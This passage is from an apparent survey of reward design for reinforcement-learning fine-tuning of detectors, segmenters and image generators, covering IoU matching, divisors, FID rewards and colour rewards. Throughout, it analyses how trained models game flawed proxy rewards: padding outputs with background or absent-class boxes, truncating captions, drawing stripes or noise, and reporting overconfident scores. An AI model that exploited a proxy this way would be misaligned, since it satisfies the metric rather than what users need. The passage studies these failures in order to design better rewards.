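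*MetricOpt* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) learns how the metric depends on the model's parameters, which avoids splitting the metric. Huang and colleagues freeze a trained detector and add 128 adjustable numbers that modify its internal features. They adjust so few because learning to predict a metric from millions of parameters is inefficient. While tuning the 128 numbers, they occasionally measure the metric and train a small network to predict it from those numbers. They then use the predictions, alongside the usual loss, to tune the numbers further. On the Pascal VOC 2007 test set, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 74.2 to 77.8 for a detector trained with the ordinary loss, and from 75.7 to 78.3 for one trained with a surrogate for AP.

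### A substitute reward for panoptic quality

Pinto and colleagues used a simpler method. They wrote a reward that a program can compute for one image, trained a model on it with REINFORCE, and checked whether the metric over the whole dataset rose.

For panoptic segmentation, they started from UViM, a model that reads a photograph and writes 256 tokens, which another network turns into a mask. The reward for class $k$ in one image was

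$$\Big[\sum_{(p,g) \in TP_k} \text{IoU}(p,g)\Big] - 0.3\,|FP_k|$$

The formula has no term for missed objects, because missing an object loses the IoU that a match would have added. In the two-image example above, the rewards are 0.8 and −0.3. Models A and B in the table get totals of 8.0 and 4.8, which rank them in the same order as their pooled PQ, because each object has the same weight in a crowded image as in a sparse one. REINFORCE preserves this equal weighting because it weights outputs by the plain difference in reward. GRPO would largely undo the equal weighting, because it divides the differences for each image by their spread.

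Pinto and colleagues chose the penalty of 0.3, but one can also work out from the PQ formula what a false segment costs. TP + FN is the number of true segments, $N$, and TP + FP is the number of predicted ones, $P$. If $S$ is the sum of matched IoUs,

$$\text{PQ} = \frac{2S}{N+P}, \qquad \Delta\text{PQ} \approx \frac{2}{N+P}\Big(\Delta S - \frac{\text{PQ}}{2}\,\Delta P\Big)$$

The approximation holds for small changes in a large dataset. At a PQ of 0.44, each additional predicted segment carries a penalty equal to losing 0.22 of IoU, whether or not it matches anything. A penalty of 0.3 for false segments is therefore roughly the right size. The exact penalty implied by PQ differs between classes and rises as the model improves, so a fixed reward can only approximate PQ.

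Training with this approximation for 30,000 steps raised PQ on the COCO validation set from 43.1% to 46.1%. An imitation-trained UViM had 45.8% using images 1280 pixels wide instead of 512. Pinto and colleagues also saw fewer incoherent segments, especially on small objects. In 10,000-step runs, PQ reached 44.6% without a reward baseline and 46.0% with a baseline from one extra output. Using seven extra outputs raised it to only 46.2%.

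### Substitute rewards for detection

The detector in these experiments outputs each box as four coordinates, a class and a confidence. After imitation training, it had an mAP of 39.2% and an average recall of 54.4% on COCO. Average recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds with at most 100 boxes per image, averaged over classes and IoU thresholds.

Pinto and colleagues first trained for recall. The reward was the number of true objects with a matching box, minus 0.3 for each duplicate (a box matching an object that already has a match). Average recall rose to 68.4%, but mAP fell to 16.8%. The reward has no penalty for boxes around empty background, so the model learned to return many poor boxes. For example, an output with three matches, one duplicate and twenty background boxes gets 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, while an output with two matches and no false boxes gets only 2.

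To raise mAP, they kept the recall reward and trained the confidences separately. After the model draws its boxes, the training program computes each box's IoU with the true objects and uses ordinary supervised learning to train the model to predict that IoU as the confidence. A background box then gets a low confidence and ranks near the bottom of the list, where it does little harm to AP. Confidences also become comparable across images. If 0.8 means the same expected IoU in both dog photographs, a false box in one should rarely outrank a correct box in the other.

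Two further changes to the reward average it over several IoU ranges and weight each class according to its frequency in the training data. A plain count of matches favours common classes, whereas mAP gives every class equal weight. In a dataset with 1,000 people and 10 toasters, finding one more toaster raises recall for toasters by 10 percentage points, but finding one more person raises recall for people by only 0.1. Dividing the reward for each match by the number of objects in its class would correct for this.

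With these changes, mAP rose from 39.2% to 54.3% and average recall rose to 67.2%. Pix2seq, a detector of the same size that also outputs boxes as tokens, had reached 47.1% mAP using altered training data and other heuristics. The tuned model returned many more boxes than before, with sensible confidences. Pinto and colleagues changed the reward and the confidence training together, so the 15-point gain cannot be credited to either alone.

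### Whether the reward followed the metric

A substitute reward can rise while the metric stalls or falls. To check for this, Pinto and colleagues plotted both on validation images during training, for detection and panoptic segmentation, and saw no significant divergence. Most of the gain in detection came early, and mAP had reached 52.3% after 20,000 of the 100,000 steps.

This check compares one proxy with another. The reward and mAP both depend on the same annotations and matching by overlap, so they could rise together even if users needed something else. In the shop example, the detector with the higher mAP gave the wrong count, and a plot of reward against mAP would not have shown this. Pinto and colleagues say that no reward is guaranteed to improve the intended use, and that a developer may need to test the model further or revise the reward.

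For example, the reward in their image captioning experiment was the metric itself, CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with captions that people wrote. CIDEr rose from 120.0 to 134.5, but some captions now broke off after "with a". Pinto and colleagues suggest that the extra words may slightly raise CIDEr, though a reader would find the caption much worse. They had similar problems when training a model to colour photographs.

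### Diversity and realism in a set of pictures

Detection metrics start from errors in single images, but some qualities of an image generator can be seen only across a set of its pictures. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that preference reward models, networks trained on human choices between pictures, score each picture separately, so these models cannot detect when a generator returns nearly the same picture every time.

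A better per-image reward would not solve this, because the expected reward is linear in the model's distribution. If one generator has an average reward of 0.6 and another 0.8, a system that uses each half the time averages 0.7. Diversity is not linear. Suppose one generator always produces the same red card, another always produces the same blue card, and diversity is the average distance between two independently generated pictures. Each generator has a diversity of 0, so a per-image reward that equalled diversity on average would have to give both cards 0. A system that used each generator half the time would then also get 0, but its true diversity is half the distance between the cards, because two of its pictures differ half the time.

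Training on expected reward alone favours a model that always draws its highest-scoring picture. A KL penalty holds this back. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ and a starting distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, the ideal result of training is

$$p^{*}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model draws two designs equally often and their rewards are 0.8 and 1.0, the ideal model at $\beta = 0.1$ draws the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. At $\beta = 0.02$ it almost never draws the other, even if many users would prefer it.

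Researchers usually measure the realism of a whole set with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network called Inception-v3 turns each picture into a list of features, and the evaluator compares their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ in the generated pictures $p$ and the real pictures $q$:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_p - \mu_q\|^2 + \text{tr}\Big(\Sigma_p + \Sigma_q - 2\big(\Sigma_q^{1/2}\Sigma_p\Sigma_q^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

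A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better, and it is usually computed from 50,000 generated images. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the feature is −1 when a dog faces left and +1 when it faces right, and the real photographs are split evenly between the two. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A generator that only draws dogs facing left has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0, so its distance is 1 + 1 = 2, even if each image could pass for a real photograph.

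### A reward for 50 pictures at once

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, a paper at the ICML conference, used FID itself as the reward. Generating 50,000 pictures for every reward would be far too expensive, and one score for all of them would give the model little guidance. For SiT, a model that draws pictures of a requested ImageNet class, they used this procedure:

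1. The model generates a reference set of 5,000 pictures, balanced across the classes.
2. The training program replaces 50 random pictures with new ones of the same classes.
3. It computes the FID of the changed set against an equally large set of real photographs. The negative of this FID is the reward for all 50 new pictures.
4. It does the same for other subsets and applies the GRPO formula to their rewards.
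5. It updates the model on the best quarter of the samples. Every 10 steps, the current model generates a fresh reference set.

After 450 steps without a KL penalty, the FID on 50,000 pictures had fallen from 8.30 to 5.77. Li and colleagues also trained the same model on ImageReward, a preference reward model that scores one picture at a time, until that reward stopped rising. This run ended with an FID of 34.26, and its pictures had little variety and strange rainbow patterns.

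A model trained on FID should do well on FID, so other measures are more informative. The Fréchet distance computed with a different network, DINOv2, fell from 230.39 to 164.88. Precision, here the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, rose from 0.698 to 0.729. Recall, the share of real pictures within the generator's range, fell from 0.753 to 0.726, while coverage, a related measure, rose from 0.870 to 0.895. The model clearly avoided the collapse seen with ImageReward, but the evidence on whether it kept all its variety is mixed.

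With longer training, the FID went back up, reaching 6.04 by training step 500. Li and colleagues generated each image in 50 steps during training but 250 during evaluation, and they attribute the worse FID to the model adapting to the shorter process.

They also found that the gains hardly carried over from the noisy sampling used in training to the faster deterministic sampling that people normally use. For EDM2, another ImageNet generator, they therefore left the sampling process unchanged. Instead, they trained a small network to choose the weights for averaging eight checkpoints from the model's original training into one model. The reward then applies to the whole averaged model, much as in *MetricOpt*, so it doesn't have to be divided among individual images. FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for EDM2-XS, the smallest version, and from 2.57 to 2.52 for EDM2-S. These gains are small, but the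 starting models already used weights from an extensive search.

All these experiments used fixed ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that written prompts would require another way to build a representative reference set.

### Credit for each picture in a set

When 50 images share one reward, training reinforces a poor image in a good subset as strongly as the rest. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) instead uses a leave-one-out reward, based on how much the FID worsens when one image is removed from the set.

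Suppose the dog generator draws three dogs facing left and one facing right. The distance from the real photographs is 0.268. Without the right-facing dog it would be 2, so that picture's reward is about +1.73. Without one of the left-facing dogs it would be 0.114, so each of those gets about −0.15. Training on these rewards makes right-facing dogs more likely, even if all four pictures are equally good. *DRAGON* (2025), which trains music generators on a Fréchet distance for audio, instead assembles a set of outputs with as low a distance as possible and contrasts it with another set.

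Passaro and colleagues give a general recipe. They add a term to each picture's ordinary reward $r(x)$ that depends on the model's current distribution $p$:

$$r_{\text{eff}}(x; p) = r(x) + \lambda\, r_{\mathcal{R}}(x; p)$$

The added term measures how much a set-level score would improve if the model made picture $x$ slightly more likely, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The PQ approximation above likewise gives each segment a value that holds only for the current model. For diversity, the added term is the negative of the picture's average similarity to other pictures the model generates for the same prompt. The program recomputes the added term as the model changes, and the policy gradient uses the total like any other reward.

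They tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with an automatic check for the requested objects as the main reward. To compare the models fairly, they measured each one's diversity when it first reached 0.96 on that check. The original model had a diversity of 0.302. Training with only an approximate KL penalty reduced this to 0.174, whereas runs with one of three set-level terms ended between 0.193 and 0.225. The terms therefore prevented part of the loss, but even the most diverse of these runs lost about a quarter of the original diversity. The terms added 3–9% to the time per training step.

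Two of the three terms also reward closeness to the original model's images, which preserves that model's biases, as Passaro and colleagues acknowledge. If the original model draws nearly every surgeon as a man, these terms help to preserve that pattern. The FID reward that Li and colleagues used instead favours closeness to real ImageNet photographs, which is a poor target when someone wants crayon drawings.

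## Matching, counting and partial credit in rewards for boxes and masks

A detector returns a list of boxes, and a per-image reward has to reduce that list to one number. Suppose a photograph contains three people and the detector can return one of three outputs:

- Output A has one box, with an IoU of 0.9.
- Output B has a box for each person, with IoUs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6.
- Output C has the boxes from B, followed by three duplicates, which match nobody because each person already has a box.

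Most users would want B. Some published rewards nevertheless give A a higher score than B, or give B and C the same score.

### Pairing boxes with objects

The scoring program first has to decide which box belongs to which object. *TARS* (Park, Kim and Ro, 2026), which trains a model to find crop pests, uses a greedy rule. Among boxes and objects of the same class, it matches the pair with the highest IoU, then repeats this with those left. *Perception-R1* (2025) instead uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the complete pairing with the highest total reward.

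The two rules can give different results in a crowd. Suppose two people stand close together, with true boxes 100 pixels wide, and the second box starts 40 pixels to the right of the first. The detector draws the first person's box 20 pixels too far left and the second person's box 22 pixels too far left. The second predicted box overlaps the first person slightly more (IoU 0.69) than the second person (0.64), so the greedy rule matches it to the first person. That leaves the other predicted box for the second person, with an IoU of 0.25. At a threshold of 0.5, the greedy rule produces one match, one false box and one missed person. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each box with the right person, at IoUs of 0.67 and 0.64, and produces two matches.

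Park and colleagues use greedy matching for the reward but Hungarian matching for evaluation, so a crowded image could score worse in training than in evaluation. When objects are well separated, both methods usually give the same pairs.

Whether the program applies the threshold before or after pairing can also change the number of matches. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) finds the pairing with the highest total IoU and then discards pairs below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, if one pairing has IoUs of 0.90 and 0.22 and the other has 0.55 and 0.55, this method picks the first, with a total of 1.12 against 1.10, and keeps only one match. Applying the threshold first would exclude the 0.22 pair, so the method would pick the second pairing and keep two matches.

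### Choosing the divisor

After pairing, most rewards add up the matched IoUs and divide by a count. The sum is 0.9 for output A and 2.2 for output B. The table shows several ways to turn the matches into a reward.

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched IoU ÷ predicted boxes | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Matched IoU ÷ true objects | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Matched IoU ÷ the larger of the two counts | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
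| F1 at IoU 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| F1 × mean matched IoU | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| AP at IoU 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| AP × min(1, true objects ÷ predicted boxes) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |

Dividing by the number of predicted boxes does not penalize missed objects, so A gets the highest score. If GRPO compared just these three outputs, the advantages would be +1.05 for A, +0.30 for B and −1.35 for C. Dividing by the number of true objects does not penalize the duplicates in C. Dividing by the larger of the two counts penalizes both errors, and only B then has a positive advantage (+1.40).

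F1 also penalizes misses and extras, but a box with an IoU of 0.51 counts as much as a perfect one. *EmbodiedMind* therefore combines F1 with the quality of the matches. The fifth row shows the scores if the two are multiplied, as in panoptic quality.

### Visual-RFT and the average over predicted boxes

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, use the first divisor in the table. Their model receives a photograph and the name of one class, and returns boxes with confidences. If $n$ is the number of predicted boxes, the overlap part of the reward is

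$$R_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{\text{IoU}_1 + \dots + \text{IoU}_n}{n}$$

where a box that has no match, or whose IoU is below a threshold, counts as zero. The model can raise this average by leaving out any box that is worse than the rest. Starting from B, dropping the box with an IoU of 0.6 raises the reward from 0.73 to 0.80, and dropping the next one raises it to 0.90, which is output A. In a photograph of a hundred people, the best strategy would be to return only the easiest box.

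*Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same detection reward and still reports good results for a small vision-language model trained on eight COCO classes, with eight images of each. The model's mAP rose from 19.6 to 47.4, while imitation training on the same images reached 30.2. The classes were bus, train, fire hydrant, stop sign, cat, dog, bed and toilet, which often appear only once in a photograph. When there is only one true object, a single accurate box is the right answer and the flaw in the average does not matter, so these results are weak evidence for using the reward on crowded scenes.

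The reward also has a confidence term. A matched box with confidence $c$ scores $c$, an unmatched box scores $1-c$, and the program averages these scores over the predicted boxes. This does little to correct the preference for A, because an unreported person has no box and so is left out of the average.

The confidence part also encourages overconfidence. If a box has a probability $p$ of matching, its expected confidence reward is

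$$p\,c + (1-p)(1-c) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,c$$

This is linear in $c$, so the best confidence is 1 whenever $p$ is above 0.5 and 0 whenever it is below. For a box with a 60% chance of matching, reporting the true 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.52, while reporting 1 gives 0.60. The two growers who wanted to share a weed detector would then have few intermediate confidences to use. A squared-error reward, $1-(c-h)^2$ with $h=1$ for a match and 0 otherwise, would fix this, because reporting 0.6 would give an average of 0.76 and reporting 1 would still give 0.60.

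Even so, the confidence part seems to help mAP, which depends on how boxes rank. When Liu and colleagues halved the confidence part's weight, mAP fell from 47.4 to 45.0.

### TARS and rare classes

Park and colleagues divide the matched IoU by the larger count, so their reward ranks B first. They tested it on IP102, a collection of crop pest photographs, starting from a model already trained by imitation. With ordinary GRPO, precision rose from 49.8% to 51.4% and recall from 50.0% to 50.9%. The gains are small, but they show that a reward covering both kinds of error can improve precision and recall together.

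F1 fell for rare pests, but this was not visible in the average. For classes with fewer than 20 training images, it fell slightly, from 23.8% to 23.5%. It fell from 31.1% to 25.7% when the starting model was one trained with a loss that emphasizes hard examples. Common pests appear in more training images, so they account for more of the updates.

Making the reward larger for rare classes would not solve this under GRPO. If an image contains one rare pest and the designer multiplies all its rewards by five, their standard deviation also grows fivefold and the advantages stay the same. TARS therefore multiplies the advantages themselves. For each class $c$, it computes

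$$t_c = \left(\frac{\bar n}{n_c}\,\text{err}_c\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of training images that contain the class, $\bar n$ is the average of that number over classes, and $\text{err}_c$ is the starting model's error on the class. The exponent $\gamma$ is 1 for detection. Suppose the average pest appears in 100 images, a rare one appears in 10, and the model's error on the rare one is 0.8. Then $t_c$ is 8. If the median class has a value of 2, the rare pest's advantages get a weight of 8/2, or 4. Classes at or below the median keep a weight of 1, and an image with several classes gets the average of their weights.

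With these weights, F1 on rare pests rose to 27.7% when training started from the first model and to 35.3% when it started from the second. Overall F1 was slightly higher than with ordinary GRPO both times. Showing rare classes more often during GRPO gave a higher F1 on rare pests (31.2% from the first model) but a lower overall F1 (49.6%, against 50.7% for TARS). A grower worried about one rare, destructive pest might therefore choose this simpler method.

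### PointRL and separate penalties for misses, extras and duplicates

*PointRL* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to mark objects with points instead of boxes. These points resemble the dots that helped people count in the aquarium study. PointRL hides the annotated boxes and masks from the model and uses them to check where the model's points fall.

Each point gets a match score between 0 and 1, and the Hungarian algorithm pairs points with objects. If $S$ is the total match score, $n$ the number of points and $m$ the number of true objects, the main part of the reward is

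$$R = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S}{n}+\frac{S}{m}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S}{m}\,K\,D$$

The first half averages two of the divisors in the table above. The second half contains a count factor $K$ and a duplicate factor $D$. The count factor is

$$K = \exp\left(-1.2\,\frac{\text{extras}}{m} - 3\,\frac{\text{shortfall}}{m}\right)$$

Here the extras are the points beyond the true number, and the shortfall is the number of points missing. With three objects, one point too many gives a factor of 0.67 and one too few gives 0.37. A designer can therefore set separate penalties for misses and extras, which F1 does not allow. $D$ is 1 minus the share of all pairs of points that lie within 5 pixels of each other.

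Now suppose the IoUs of the three outputs are match scores for points. A is two points short, so $K$ is 0.14 and its reward is 0.32. B gets 0.73. C has three extra points, so $K$ is 0.30. If each of these duplicates lies almost on top of an earlier point, 3 of the 15 possible pairs are too close, so $D$ is 0.8 and C's reward is 0.36. During training, a further rule caps the reward at 0.30 for responses with repeated points on one object. Pinto and colleagues used a simpler rule that deducted 0.3 per duplicate but did not penalize boxes on empty background.

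In tests on PointArena, a benchmark for pointing, the full reward raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 56.1% to 65.6%. A version that scored only location reached 60.2%, and one that also scored coverage of the true objects reached 62.4%. On counting questions, which require the right number of points with every point on an object, the full reward scored 60.7%, the location-only version 59.2% and the version with coverage 57.1%. These differences amount to a few images out of roughly 200, and Su and colleagues trained each version only once. They also never removed the count or duplicate factor alone, so the tests cannot show how much either contributed.

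Some annotations support only a count. For a training image with point annotations and $n$ true objects, *Train the Agent, Not the Expert* (2026) gives a predicted count $\hat n$ a reward of $5 - 8|\hat n - n|/n$, with a minimum of −3. The counts from A, B and C would earn −0.33, 5 and −3. This reward may suit the shop that wants to count people at the till, since it needs only a total. But a miss and a false detection cancel out, so the reward would be a poor choice for a robot that has to reach each object.

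### VLM-R1 and the classes absent from an image

Using AP as the reward would give B and C the same score of 1, even though AP looks safer than an invented formula because researchers already use it for evaluation. Once the detector has found all three people, boxes at the end of the list do not change the area under the precision-recall curve.

In VLM-R1, Shen and colleagues found a second loophole. Besides their work on boxing one described object, they trained a vision-language model to find every object on a list. Each prompt listed full descriptions of objects in the photograph, plus one to three descriptions taken from other photographs. To compute the reward, they ran COCO's official evaluation code on each response. This code skips any class with no annotated object, so boxes drawn for the absent objects did not lower the reward.

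Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, and the prompt asks for dogs, cats and surfboards. One response boxes the two dogs. Another boxes the dogs and also adds boxes for a cat and a surfboard that aren't there. The code computes AP for dogs alone, so both responses get a reward of 1. If the model is unsure whether a cat is present, it should always add a box for one, because the box can raise the reward but can't lower it.

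False boxes did count in the evaluation, because the prompt listed all 80 COCO classes for every photograph and each class appeared somewhere in the test set. Berman and colleagues had found the reverse with per-image IoU, which heavily penalized spurious classes.

Shen and colleagues fixed their reward by multiplying mAP by a length factor:

$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{number of true objects}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right) \times \text{mAP}$$

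In the dog example, the response with four boxes now gets 2/4 × 1, or 0.5. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
| Imitation | 18.5 | 53.15 | 39.40 | 26.50 |
| Reward: AP at IoU 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.33 | 31.85 | 21.46 |
| Reward: mAP | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |
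| Reward: mAP × length factor | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 | 31.01 |

The COCO figures come from a subset without the most crowded classes. OVDEval is a benchmark of harder descriptions, many of which match nothing in the image, and its score is a stricter form of AP.

Training on mAP left mAP lower than before training. Responses grew much longer and contained many repeated boxes. Precision fell by 10 points while recall stayed about the same, so the additional boxes found almost no new objects. With the length factor, responses stayed short, and the model began to identify which objects were present before drawing any boxes.

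The training data also mattered. When Shen and colleagues trained on COCO images, whose labels are mostly single words, mAP fell to 12.6, and they suspect that richer descriptions teach the model more. The improvement on OVDEval was uneven. The score for celebrities rose from 13.2 to 55.0, but the score for objects in a described position fell from 47.9 to 42.9.

### When one more box raises the reward

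In the 3-billion-parameter model, precision rose by 11.3 points and recall by 10.1. The gap was much wider in the larger models, where precision rose by 19.7 points and recall by 7.8 at 7 billion parameters, and by 16.8 and 1.1 at 32 billion. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the length factor, which makes the model more cautious about adding boxes.

To see how cautious, suppose there are three true objects and the detector has found two. It is considering one more box, which might contain the third. The table gives the chance of success above which adding the box raises the expected reward, assuming for simplicity that every match has an IoU of 1. In the last column, the detector has already drawn one false box, ranked third.

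| Reward | Two correct boxes so far | Two correct, one false |
|---|---|---|
| Matched IoU ÷ predicted boxes | no chance is high enough | 67% |
| Matched IoU ÷ the larger count | any chance | 67% |
| F1 | 40% | 33% |
| AP | any chance | any chance |
| AP × length factor | any chance | 89% |

In the bottom right case, the reward is 0.67 without the new box. With it, the length factor is 3/4, so the reward falls to 0.50 if the box is wrong and rises only to 0.69 if it is right. Adding the box therefore raises the expected reward only if the box has more than an 89% chance of being right. A detector that has drawn too few boxes gets no such penalty for adding one, but it has no access to the true number, so over many photographs it should learn to leave out doubtful boxes.

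This caution suits users who are seriously harmed by a false box, such as the grower whose machine cuts whatever the detector boxes. It works poorly for the grower who sprays, or for a rescue team searching aerial photographs for a missing person, because they can dismiss a false box but may never look where the detector drew nothing.

F1 requires much less certainty. In general, a new box raises F1 if its chance of success is more than half the current F1, which is never above 50%. A designer who wants to keep AP could also soften the length factor by taking its square root. This would lower the 89% in the table to 41%, and C would still score less than B (0.71 against 1).

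### Graded and thresholded credit

A designer also has to decide how much credit an imperfect match deserves. A thresholded reward gives full credit to matches that pass the threshold and none to the rest. *VisionReasoner* (2025) gives each pair of predicted and true objects up to three points, one each for an IoU above a threshold, box coordinates close enough to the true ones, and a marked point close enough to the true centre. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the pairing that earns the most points. *VideoSeg-R1* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adopts these rewards for marking objects in video.

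Thresholds can give different outputs the same reward, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a localization reward that discards poor matches, averages the IoU of the rest and checks whether the average reaches 0.5. The average is 0.9 for A and, once duplicates are removed, 0.73 for B and C. All three pass, so they receive the same localization reward.

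Ties are also likely when the model is weak. If four attempts at a difficult object have IoUs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 gives every attempt a reward of zero. With the IoU itself as the reward, the best attempt has an advantage of +1.34 and the model can improve. Park and colleagues give credit for IoUs below 0.5 to reflect such differences, even though they evaluate with F1 at a threshold of 0.5.

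However, graded credit can favour tightly fitting boxes over locating every object. Suppose one output has IoUs of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.45 for the three people, and another has 0.75 for each. Their averages are 0.78 and 0.75, so a graded reward scores the first output higher, although it locates only two people at the usual threshold. A thresholded reward gives the first output two thirds of the marks and the second full marks.

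As a compromise, *Visual-RFT* gives no reward below an IoU threshold and the actual IoU above it. When Liu and colleagues varied the threshold on eight COCO classes, 0.5 gave an mAP of 47.4, compared with 45.1 at 0.3 and 43.6 at 0.7. They suggest that the low threshold accepts too many poor boxes and the high one leaves too few successes to learn from. The other two thresholds still beat imitation training by more than 13 points, so the threshold mattered less than the training method. The best threshold probably also depends on the starting model, since a stronger one would reach 0.7 more often.

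Another compromise is quantized credit, which rises in steps, as it does when the reward is averaged over the ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A box with an IoU of 0.78 passes six of them and earns 0.6, while a box with 0.72 passes five and earns 0.5. Quantizing can keep GRPO from magnifying trivial differences. IoUs of 0.53, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.51 each earn 0.1, so the model learns nothing from differences that may only reflect how an annotator drew the box. The steps need not be equal. The participants who compared box sizes mostly had no preference at an IoU of 0.9, so a designer could give full credit at 0.9 and above.

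### What overlap misses in a mask

With masks, a program can score each object separately or merge all the masks first. *Train the Agent, Not the Expert* merges them and uses 8 × IoU − 3 as the reward. (If this were the only reward, GRPO would give the same advantages as with plain IoU.) Suppose two people cover 10,000 pixels each and a distant child covers 400. A mask that matches the first two exactly but leaves out the child has a merged IoU of 20,000/20,400, or 0.98. Scoring each person separately and averaging would give 0.67.

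Merging is reasonable in background-blurring software, which does not need to separate one person from the next, but it would be dangerous in a system that must detect every pedestrian.

The same edge error lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. A mask that extends one pixel too far on every side has an IoU of 0.96 for an object 100 pixels square, but only 0.69 for one 10 pixels square. With a threshold of 0.7, only the larger object's mask would pass.

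An IoU reward can penalize errors on thin structures too little or too much. If a person covers 20,000 pixels and is holding a fishing rod that covers 600, a mask that omits the rod still has an IoU of 0.97, so the model has little incentive to include it. But if the object is a cable three pixels wide, a mask shifted one pixel to the side has an IoU of only 0.5, and a mask shifted two pixels has an IoU of 0.2.

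Overlap also captures little about the shape of an error. A mask of a square 100 pixels wide can lose 10% of the area through one large notch or by shrinking about 2.6 pixels on every side. The IoU is 0.90 in both cases, but someone cutting out a product photograph would notice the notch immediately and might not notice the shrinking.

A contour score can distinguish these errors. It measures what share of the predicted mask's edge lies within a few pixels of the true edge, and vice versa, then combines the two shares as F1 does. With a tolerance of three pixels, the shrunken mask would get almost full marks, while the notched one would lose some. A policy gradient doesn't need a differentiable reward, so a designer could use this score directly. It might suit radiotherapy, where the length of outline that clinicians had to redraw predicted their correction time much better than Dice did.

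A contour score should not replace overlap. If an upright strip is six pixels wide and the mask is shifted three pixels to the right, both long edges are still within the tolerance, but the IoU is only 0.33. The tolerance would have to shrink with the object, or the reward would have to include both scores.

Xu and colleagues evaluate *VideoSeg-R1* on contour accuracy, but the accuracy part of their reward consists of IoU and the distances of boxes and points. They add one reward concerning the area around the object's edge. The model gives SAM 2, the separate segmenter, a box, a central point and a "negative" point that marks background. The negative point earns credit if it lies outside the object but within 40 pixels of it, where it can help SAM 2 tell the object from its surroundings.

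Adding the negative point to the box and central point raised the average IoU on ReasonSeg, a benchmark of indirect descriptions, from 68.2% to 69.8%. On the video benchmark ReVOS, the mean of region and contour accuracy rose from 60.3% to 61.1%. Training left SAM 2 unchanged, as in many such systems, so even a reward for exact contours could improve the mask only through better boxes and points. If SAM 2 left the fishing rod out of the mask whatever the prompt, every response in the group would produce a mask without it, and the reward would give the model nothing to learn from.

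## Hand-written rewards for generated images

The rewards for boxes and masks compare each output with an annotation. Generated images usually have no annotation, but a designer can still write a rule that scores the image itself. The rule can use pixel statistics, compare the prompt with a machine-written caption of the image, check for the requested objects with an object detector, or read any text in the image and check its spelling.

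### Pixel statistics

The simplest hand-written rewards use only the pixels. Black and colleagues used JPEG file size as the reward and fixed every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, so the size depended only on how well the picture compressed. With a reward for small files, the model removed the backgrounds behind its animals and smoothed what was left. With a reward for large files, it added sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually it drew only noise. Neither reward penalized the model for losing the animal, because file size does not measure whether one is present.

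Pinto and colleagues wrote a more ambitious pixel rule for a model that colours grey photographs. This task has no single right answer, because a grey car could have been red or blue. After imitation training, the model often chose faded colours, and they wanted vivid ones. Their program converts each picture to the Lab colour space, where $L$ is lightness, $a$ runs from green to red and $b$ runs from blue to yellow. Grey pixels have $a = b = 0$. The reward is

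$$R = v \times H, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $v$ is the share of pixels with $a^2 + b^2 > 10$, and $p_k$ is the share of pixels whose hue falls in the $k$-th of seven equal bins. $H$ is the entropy of the hues, which is zero when every pixel has the same hue. Because the two terms are multiplied, a grey picture and an all-orange picture both get a reward of zero.

The largest possible $v$ is 1. For $H$, the logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average:

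$$H = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{1}{p_k} \;\le\; \ln\sum_k p_k \cdot \frac{1}{p_k} = \ln 7 \approx 1.95$$

The two sides are equal only when each hue covers exactly one seventh of the picture. Suppose the model colours a photograph that is half field and half sky, and every pixel passes the threshold:

| Colouring | $v$ | $H$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green field, blue sky | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Purple field, orange sky | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
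| Seven equal stripes of different hues | 1 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The reward ignores which object has which colour, and the stripes get the maximum whatever the photograph shows. A photograph of a snowy street in its true colours might have only 5% of its pixels above the threshold, so its reward could not exceed 0.10.

After 1,000 training steps, $v$ had risen from 0.46 to 0.97 and $H$ from 1.03 to 1.84. The reward rose from 0.41 to 1.79, or 92% of the maximum. An entropy of 1.84 corresponds to an even spread over about 6.3 hues ($e^{1.84}$), compared with 2.8 hues before training. Few real scenes contain that many hues in similar amounts, so the model probably gave some objects the wrong colour. The rise in $v$ and $H$ shows that the pictures became more colourful. Pinto and colleagues also describe their sample pictures as more vivid, but they report no user study, so it is unclear whether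 people preferred the new pictures or found them believable.

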